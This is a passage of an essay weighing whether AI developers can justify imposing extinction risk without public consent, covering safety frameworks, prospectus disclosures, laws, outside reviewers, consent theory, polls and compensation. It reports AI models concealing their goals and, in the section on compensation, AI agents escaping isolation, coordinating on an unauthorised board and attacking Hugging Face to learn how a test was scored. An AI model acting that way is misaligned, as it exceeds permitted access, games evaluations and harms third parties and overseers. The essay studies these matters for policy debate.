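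He is right that the risk is not fixed. But if Anthropic and its competitors can change the odds, the farmer's life depends on their decisions, and the farmer has no part in those. An estimate of 10 to 25% also has to include the chance that some of these companies choose badly.

Amodei calls a halt or a pause "infeasible and undesirable" and gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that people can build it safely. He adds that if Anthropic ever stopped believing this, it would stop building AI. The first reason does not apply to a pause that authoritarian states joined. The benefits would justify only the risk needed to get them. The third reason needs evidence most, since Hubinger said in September that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Amodei's condition for stopping depends on what Anthropic believes,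 so outsiders cannot enforce it.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks capabilities in three areas, biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and rates dangerous ones "High" or "Critical". A model with a High capability needs safeguards before release, and one with a Critical capability also needs them during development. An internal group of safety advisers makes recommendations, and the company's leadership decides.

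OpenAI's central test is whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, not whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. A developer can pass this test without comparing AGI with any safer way to get the same benefits. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it does not specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work.

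OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, according to *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*. Under *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall danger. It must also remain more protective than the rival. These conditions are better than general permission to follow competitors, though OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

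The framework has had practical effects. In August 2026 OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its unreleased Astra model. It told the public the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), and it slowed its work. The framework worked as intended if OpenAI was right that its safeguards were good enough by the model's release in September, but nobody outside the company had to agree that they were.

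Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), updated in April, identifies capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. Google presents it partly as a way to enable innovation. In the February 2025 version, Google warned that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* promises to involve outside parties "where required or appropriate", which leaves Google much discretion over when to do so. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the update, welcomes its higher security standard but finds the new governance section thin and outside accountability limited.

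### What Anthropic told investors

Prospective shareholders received the bluntest warning. Before a company can sell shares to the American public, it must publish a prospectus describing the main risks to investors. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and devoted 93 of its 335 pages to risks, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the risk section ran to about 69,800 words, more than four times as many as Meta's.

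Most of those pages concern ordinary matters such as competition, key staff and regulation. But Anthropic also warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that people inside the company share this concern. It says its models do a growing part of its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work. Some models have become better at concealing their goals, and the company's ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result" (quoted in Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

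A prospectus tells investors how they could be harmed, so Anthropic explains how these dangers could affect its business. For example, if AI develops too fast for adequate safety measures, there could be accidents, new regulation and damage to the company's reputation. The law requires this disclosure and Anthropic can hardly be blamed for complying, but the prospectus presents a death such as the farmer's mainly as something that might lower the share price.

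Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic still plays down the danger, mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating misalignment as a fairly ordinary technical problem. He also reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic's business will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement. Amodei's November essay proposes legal speed limits to prevent the full version of recursive self-improvement. The two positions are compatible if the limits bind every company, but Anthropic has told investors to expect it to pursue a process that its chief executive wants governments to restrain.

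Brian Mulberry, a market strategist whom Ortutay interviewed, praised the disclosure rules because they help people decide "if they want to participate". That is a good defence of the rules as they apply to investors, who can buy a different share or keep their money if they think Anthropic is too dangerous, and can sue if the prospectus misled them. But reading the same warning gives the farmer no way to decline the risk.

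AI developers owe more to people who cannot decline the risk than to investors, who can, but the law currently gives them less than it gives investors. Suppose the owner of a flat knows that its boiler might explode. She should tell prospective buyers, who can then walk away. The family upstairs would also like to be told, but a warning would not protect them if the boiler exploded. She owes them a repair, or at least a good reason for keeping the boiler on, and they need an inspector who can turn it off.

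### What the law requires

Governments have begun to turn the companies' voluntary practices into legal duties. GovAI notes that safety frameworks such as Anthropic's served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. As a result, these laws largely require developers to follow policies they write themselves.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. The act defines this as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of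 Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Large developers also send that office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

The summaries of internal risks cover the stage when the public knows least about a model, but the public cannot see them. Only the state's attorney general can sue over a violation, and the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is trivial for a company worth more than a trillion dollars.

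New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It follows the Californian law closely but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident, and it creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would also have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor's amendments removed this ban, so developers will have to describe their precautions without having to convince anyone that the remaining risk is reasonable.

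The EU's AI Act goes further, placing duties on companies whose models could pose "systemic" risks. A Code of Practice published in July 2025 offers them one way to comply, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed it. Before putting such a model on the European market, a signatory must send a report to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, explaining in detail why the risks are acceptable and what conditions would make them unacceptable. It must normally also bring in independent evaluators. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide revenue, and it can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market.

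OpenAI (2026) published a separate document in May, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets the Californian and European requirements. The framework includes a procedure for deciding whether a systemic risk is acceptable, and covers harmful manipulation and loss of control as well as weapons and cyberattacks. This is some evidence that the code has changed what a developer commits to in writing.

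Requiring a developer to explain to a public authority why a risk is acceptable comes close to requiring it to justify the risk. But the EU has only about 450 million people, under 6% of those who would die in a human extinction. The public sees at most summaries of these reports. Withdrawing a dangerous model from the European market would also do little if its developer was using it internally in California.

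### The outside reviewers

Since developers write most of these documents themselves, readers need someone independent to check them. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company had not adequately supported this claim. METR did not say that the risk was high, but someone who read only Anthropic's report might have missed the gap in its argument.

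Anthropic has since given its reviewers more freedom. When METR reviewed the misalignment section of the August report, Anthropic could veto or redact the review, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. For a second review, published on 5 November, METR saw a private version of the report and extensive internal data. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could say whether anything had been redacted and whether METR's conclusions depended on it.

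In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An outside body that agrees with the main conclusion and disputes an important detail gives the public more reason to trust both judgements.

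Anthropic announced in October that six METR staff would have access similar to that of its own employees, and compared them to examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes the job of such evaluators as verifying safety practices, reporting incidents and monitoring metrics such as how much AI research is done by AI. Other evaluators at Anthropic have less access and more limited rights to publish.

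OpenAI followed in November with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works on an agreed range of questions. They publish independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These assessors have less power than bank examiners, who work for a public authority that can restrict a bank's business without the bank's consent. Anthropic invited METR in, and neither company has given its assessors authority to stop a model. The assessors can embarrass a developer and perhaps alert a government, but they depend on others to act.

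Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and Anthropic has removed information that readers would need to judge the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not requested one for the August report, and thinks it should next time. Anthropic's voluntary arrangements with METR now go well beyond what the policy requires.

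### Disclosure and justification

The table compares the main documents. "Power to refuse" means that the document itself gives someone the power to reject the risk, so it excludes the national security authority that the White House used against two Anthropic models in June.

| Document | Addressee | Risk stated | Benefit weighed | Alternatives considered | Outside check | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
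| Anthropic's August risk report | The public, with redactions | "Low" for misalignment | Required by its policy | Rivals' conduct, if Anthropic relies on it | METR reviewed two sections | No outsider |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | The public | Levels of capability that could cause severe harm | Not the central test | Looser rules if a rival is careless | Four embedded assessors | No outsider |
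| Google's Frontier Safety Framework | The public | Levels of capability that could cause severe harm | Innovation is an aim | Not required | "Where required or appropriate" | No outsider |
| Anthropic's prospectus | Investors | "Catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" | Mainly as business prospects | Losing to rivals | Securities regulator and courts | Each investor, over their own money |
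| Summary of internal risks under SB 53 | California's Office of Emergency Services | Catastrophic risk from internal use | Not required | Not required | Attorney general can sue over violations | None |
| Model report under the EU code | The EU's AI Office | Why systemic risks are acceptable | Not a separate requirement | Not a separate requirement | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | European Commission, within the EU |

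Developers can fairly reply that they disclose more than the law requires. No statute obliged Anthropic to weigh benefits against risks, admit that its bioweapon filters had been off, or let METR publish criticism of its reasoning. OpenAI likewise says that some of its internal practices go beyond legal requirements. If critics treat each disclosure as an admission of wrongdoing, companies may become less open, as geoengineering researchers decided to do after the Harvard dispute. The public would then know less about the danger and be no safer.

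Critics answer that a company can describe a danger accurately over hundreds of pages without justifying why the farmer should have to face it. The table shows that the documents are weakest on alternatives. Anthropic and OpenAI both consider what careless rivals might do, but no developer has to show in these documents that the benefits of AGI are out of reach by safer means. The dispute over the ferret experiments showed that people can often judge whether safer means would work even when they disagree about the probability of disaster.

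Anthropic partly agrees with its critics. It writes in its policy that it would probably be best for third parties to govern all frontier developers and decide which safety arguments are adequate. Amodei's proposed law would require risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and limits on the pace of development. For now, though, Amodei and one of his employees make the final decision on whether Anthropic's risk assessment is adequate.

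## Whether a justification can replace consent

Suppose a frontier developer met all its critics' demands by publishing its risk estimate with every assumption, showing that no safer technology could bring the same benefits, and persuading independent reviewers that it had taken every reasonable precaution. The farmer in Malawi would then have good reasons to accept the risk, but he or she still would not have consented to it. Some philosophers think that good enough reasons can replace consent, and doctors rely on a similar idea when they operate on an unconscious patient.

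### What people would agree to

Hypothetical consent, one of the three models Wong distinguished, is the simplest version of this idea. A developer could say that informed and reasonable people would agree to AGI because it might cure the diseases that will otherwise kill them. On this view, it does not matter that nobody has asked them.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, in *The Original Position* (1973), objected that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". He imagines two people who discover halfway through a hand of poker that a card is missing. One wants to abandon the hand, and the other refuses because he is about to win. The player who refuses would surely have agreed to abandon it if someone had raised the possibility before the game. Dworkin thinks this shows only that abandoning the hand is fair. In his view, an agreement the player never made adds nothing to the reasons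 that make it fair.

People's answers also change as they learn more. In another of Dworkin's examples, a man would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, but on Tuesday he learns that it is valuable. No court should make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday. Similarly, the public might have agreed to AGI research in 2015, when OpenAI started and few people were talking about extinction. That agreement would not commit anyone to accepting the risk after hearing Hubinger's estimate.

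*Hypothetical Consent and Justification* (2000) defends theories that rely on hypothetical consent. One possible defence is that a principle which reasonable people would accept is probably a good one, even if it does not bind them as a promise would. On this defence, however, hypothetical consent is only a way of testing the developer's reasons and does not give the developer permission.

Dworkin allows one kind of exception, as when a doctor finds a man unconscious and bleeding and has every reason to think he would want a transfusion. That helps to justify the transfusion even if the man later converts to another religion and condemns the doctor. The man lost nothing by not being asked, because he would have said yes at the time.

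The philosopher David Estlund, who coined the phrase "expert/boss fallacy", draws a distinction that helps explain this exception. The doctor asks what this particular man would choose, given the beliefs and wishes he already has. Social contract theorists usually ask what anyone would choose if they were rational or moral, which has much less to do with the man's own will. A developer who says that reasonable people would accept AGI is making the second kind of claim. To make the first kind, it would have to find out what people actually want, which it could do by asking them because, unlike the patient, they are conscious.

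### When refusing would be wrong

Estlund's own proposal is what he calls normative consent. Most people accept that consent sometimes has no force, for example when someone signs a contract at gunpoint. Estlund suggests that a refusal can also have no force. In his example, a flight attendant is organising help for the injured after a plane crash and tells a passenger to do as she says. The passenger refuses. Estlund thinks that because the refusal is wrong, the passenger has the same duty to follow her instructions as if he had agreed. He would have that duty even if she had no time to ask him.

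Normative consent gives a better answer than a universal veto in the case of the asteroid that threatens the Earth. Someone who forbids the attempt to deflect it endangers everyone else for no good reason, so the others may ignore the objection.

Whether it would be wrong to refuse AGI depends partly on the size of the risk. Suppose AGI were nearly certain to cure cancer and had a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. A healthy woman who refused it would be denying millions of people a cure to avoid a risk to herself about as large as that of driving 250 miles. Her refusal might well be wrong. If the chance of killing everyone were 10%, her refusal would not be wrong. Curran's passer-by does not have to cross the road to save a choking child if doing so gives him a 10% chance of dying, and the farmer would also be risking the lives of a whole family.

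Refusal is also easier to defend when people have alternatives. If specialised medical AI could find the same cures, or if ten more years of research would cut the risk to 2%, people have a good reason to say "not yet".

Developers have a better case if they argue that a careless rival would otherwise build superintelligence. If that is certain, stopping only the careful company puts everyone in more danger, much as forbidding the attempt to stop the asteroid would. But people can refuse consent to both companies and support a worldwide ban. Doing so would be wrong only if the ban had little hope of working, and developers can't show this while governments have hardly tried to negotiate one.

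Estlund developed normative consent mainly to explain authority, the power to give people duties by giving them orders. The idea is harder to apply to people's bodies. Suppose a man wrongly refuses to give half a litre of blood to save a stranger, and nobody else has the right blood type. Doctors may criticise him, but they may not tie him down and take his blood. If a wrong refusal protects his blood, it should usually protect his life too. The asteroid case is different because the objector is stopping other people from saving themselves, whereas the man is only keeping what is his.

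Other philosophers doubt that Estlund's idea works even for governments. Edmundson (2011) describes a "problem of massive nonconsent" for theories that base the duty to obey the state on consent, since hardly anyone has agreed to obey. He argues that these theories, including Estlund's, don't have enough of the virtues of real consent to establish such a duty. Establishing one would be even harder for a private company, because the public doesn't elect it.

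Normative consent therefore helps a public body more than a developer. Eight billion people cannot each have their own policy on superintelligence, so someone who rejects every fair procedure for choosing one leaves the choice to whichever company moves fastest. That refusal may well be wrong, and if it is, a farmer who loses a fair vote could be bound by the result. But a company that skips the vote because it is sure people ought to say yes commits the expert/boss fallacy, even if it is right.

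### Research on patients who cannot consent

American law has a detailed procedure for exposing people to risk without their consent. Since 1996 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has let researchers test emergency treatments on some patients who can't be asked, such as people whose hearts have stopped. The FDA called this a "narrow exception" in *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent* (1996).

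An institutional review board, the committee that oversees a study on people, must approve the research, and a doctor who is not taking part in it must agree. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research*, the board has to find that the study meets every condition on a list:

- Emergency: the patients' lives are in danger, existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, and researchers need evidence about what is safe and works.
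- No feasible consent: the patients are too ill to consent, the treatment cannot wait for someone with legal authority to speak for them, and researchers have no reasonable way to identify likely patients beforehand.
- Direct benefit: animal and other early studies suggest that the treatment could help these patients themselves, and its risks are reasonable given their condition and the standard treatment.
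- Necessity: researchers could not practicably do the study without the exception.
- Time limit: researchers work out how long they have before the treatment would be too late, and use that time to try to reach a legal representative, or failing that a relative who can object.
- Community consultation: researchers or the board consult representatives of the communities where the study will take place and from which the patients will come.
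- Public disclosure: those communities learn the plans, risks and expected benefits before the study starts, and the results afterwards.
- Independent monitoring: a separate committee oversees the study's data.

The patient or someone close to them must also hear about the study as soon as possible and can end the patient's participation at any time without penalty.

| Condition | Whether building AGI meets it |
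|---|---|
| Emergency | For the dying patient, but not for the child or most other people |
| No feasible consent | No, because most adults can answer and many have elected representatives |
| Direct benefit | Uncertain, because weaker models are poor evidence and the farmer may gain little |
| Necessity | Only if consent has to come from every person |
| Time limit | No developer has shown when it would be too late to ask |
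| Community consultation | No developer has consulted the world's population about whether to build it |
| Public disclosure | Partly, through risk reports and system cards |
| Independent monitoring | Partly, because outside assessors can publish findings but cannot stop a model |

The rule is for patients who need treatment immediately, and the child has 70 years left. The child therefore does not meet the first condition, though Bostrom's comparison with heart surgery might suggest that everyone does, since everyone will eventually die. A developer could argue instead that the emergency is the race with careless rivals, and that treaties and voluntary pauses are unproven treatments. This is a better argument, but building a safer superintelligence first is also an unproven treatment.

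AGI most clearly fails the condition about consent. The exception lets researchers proceed without asking patients who are unable to answer, but researchers can't use it to avoid a refusal. When researchers tested PolyHeme, a blood substitute, on trauma patients in the mid-2000s, people in the cities involved could opt out in advance by wearing a blue bracelet. People have no similar way to opt out of superintelligence.

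A developer probably cannot get eight billion people to agree, just as researchers cannot ask a patient in a coma. But those researchers still have to look for the patient's representative, then a relative, and consult the community as well. The developer should likewise look for the best available substitute, which would be a body with a good claim to speak for everyone.

The rule also makes it harder for researchers to look for a more lenient board. If a board decides it cannot approve a study, the sponsor must promptly tell the FDA and any other board reviewing a similar study by that sponsor. A frontier developer has no comparable duty. If one country rejected its plans, it could try another, much as self-driving car companies moved their tests from California to Arizona.

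Medical research may be the wrong comparison for a decision about a whole population. Cities put chlorine in drinking water without asking each resident, and few people think only an emergency could justify this. But a public authority makes that decision, and residents can complain to it or vote its members out. If this is the better comparison, a public authority should decide about AGI too.

### What people say when asked

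AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 American adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points. Another 27% chose "about right" and 8% chose "too slow" (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

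Quinnipiac asked about extinction more directly in a poll published on 30 September: "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" According to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 38% of American adults were very concerned, 35% were somewhat concerned, and 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all. The answers do not show how large respondents thought the danger was. The words "could potentially" make it easy to express concern, and someone who is somewhat concerned may still think extinction very unlikely.

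Other questions in the same poll included possible downsides of prioritizing safety. Of the respondents, 86% supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) adds that 81% thought safety mattered more than staying ahead in innovation, while 14% thought the opposite. When Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of development, 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down.

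Poll results depend heavily on which answers people can choose. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns against superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 American adults and found just under two-thirds in favour of an immediate pause until developers proved that advanced AI was safe. That is about twice the share who chose stopping in Quinnipiac's poll. The year between the surveys may explain some of the difference, but another likely reason is that Quinnipiac's respondents could choose to slow down instead. A poll reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* in September 2026 also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

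The view that AI is moving too fast seems less sensitive to wording. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a February survey that also offered "not sure" as an answer. Although 16% chose it, 63% said "too quickly", almost the same share as in AP-NORC's poll seven months later. Only 19% said the pace was about right, and 2% said it was too slow.

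Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compares five surveys about AI in general for Our World in Data. He includes only surveys with random samples, because polls that anyone can join online may be badly biased. All five found more negative views than positive ones:

- Pew surveyed 3,488 adults in June 2026. It found 52% more concerned than excited about AI and 9% more excited than concerned, while 37% chose the middle answer.
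- Gallup surveyed 3,270 adults in May, and only 9% gave a positive answer.
- Quinnipiac surveyed 1,397 adults in March, and 55% expected AI to do more harm than good, against 34% who expected more good.
- The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,320 adults in June and July and also found more negative views than positive ones.
- Ipsos surveyed 2,545 adults in October, and 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society, against 2% who called it "extremely good".

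Americans may be unusual, however. Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). People can feel positive about AI because it helps them at work and still reject a 10% risk of extinction, but American polls clearly don't show what the rest of the world thinks.

None of these polls amounts to consent or refusal. Consent is an act that changes what other people may do. A patient who tells a survey what she thinks of heart surgery has neither authorised nor cancelled her own operation. People who answer a poll about AI know that no company has promised to act on the result. Most have heard little about the size of the risk, the likely benefits or the alternatives. Even if all 2,140 people in AP-NORC's sample had meant to give permission, they could not have given it for anyone else.

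So the 64% have not vetoed AGI and the 27% have not authorised it, but the polls are evidence of what people want. A developer that claims the public would agree if asked would have to explain why so many Americans want companies to slow down. It might answer that they would change their minds if they knew more about the benefits, but it cannot expect them to take its word for that. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

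A citizens' assembly could test whether informed people would agree, but the one Landemore and Tang suggested was still only a proposal. Even a well-run assembly might not have the authority to consent for everyone. In 2017, an Irish assembly of 99 citizens recommended changing the constitution's ban on abortion, but the change needed a referendum, and about two-thirds of voters approved it the following year.

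Americans do not agree on who should make such decisions about AI. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, the most popular choices to decide on the development of advanced AI were international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations, with AI companies fourth. In AP-NORC's survey, 39% of respondents said neither main party could be trusted to do a good job on AI.

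### What a developer would still owe

A hiker caught in a blizzard breaks a window to get into a locked cabin, where he eats the owner's food and burns the furniture to keep warm. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg used this example in 1978 to show that someone can be justified in infringing another person's rights. The hiker is right to save his life, but he should still pay for the window, the food and the furniture.

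If the owner had told the hiker to help himself, the hiker would owe no compensation. A justification can therefore make an act permissible without having all the effects of consent. The Minnesota Supreme Court reached a similar result in *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910). A ship's crew kept it tied to a dock during a storm, and the waves drove it against the dock. The court thought keeping the ship tied up was a sensible way to save it, but its owner still had to pay $500 for the damage to the dock.

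By the same reasoning, an AI developer should compensate anyone it harms, even if it had an excellent justification for taking the risk. It can do this when the harm is limited. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be learning how the test was scored. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot".

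California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Los Angeles Times reports that the state considers the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A court can decide whether that is true, and Hugging Face can calculate its losses. Feinberg's example suggests that OpenAI should cover those losses even if it took every reasonable precaution, because Hugging Face never agreed to be part of the test. The law may not require this, and the state's lawsuit may not bring Hugging Face any money.

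For larger disasters, developers would need insurance. Nolan reports that Anthropic's prospectus warns that a catastrophic AI incident might be more than any single insurer, or perhaps even the whole insurance industry, could cover. Insurance also protects people before anything goes wrong, because an insurer that might have to pay can demand safety inspections and charge careless companies more. If insurers will not cover a risk, victims may have to bear the losses themselves.

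Nuclear power companies had a similar problem in the 1950s. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which now requires operators to carry private insurance and contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident. The act also limits how much they pay. Such a scheme could compensate victims of a large AI cyberattack, though a low limit on payments would shift part of the cost onto the public.

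No scheme could compensate people after an extinction, so any payment would have to come first. At Jones's figure of $250,000 for a year of an American's life, forty years would be worth roughly $10 million, and compensation for a 10% chance of losing them would be $1 million. Paying that to each of 340 million Americans would cost $340 trillion, more than 200 times what Anthropic was worth when it went public. Even for a 0.1% risk, the total would be $3.4 trillion. The $340 trillion figure is probably too low, because when a danger is already high, people usually want much more than ten times as much money to accept ten times the danger.

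A developer might instead offer medicines and economic growth as compensation. But most of the benefits that could justify so large a risk would arrive only if superintelligence went well, and people killed in a catastrophe would never receive them. The farmer would need to benefit before the launch and be free to refuse the offer. If the developer went ahead regardless of the farmer's answer, it would not be giving the benefits in exchange for the farmer's agreement.
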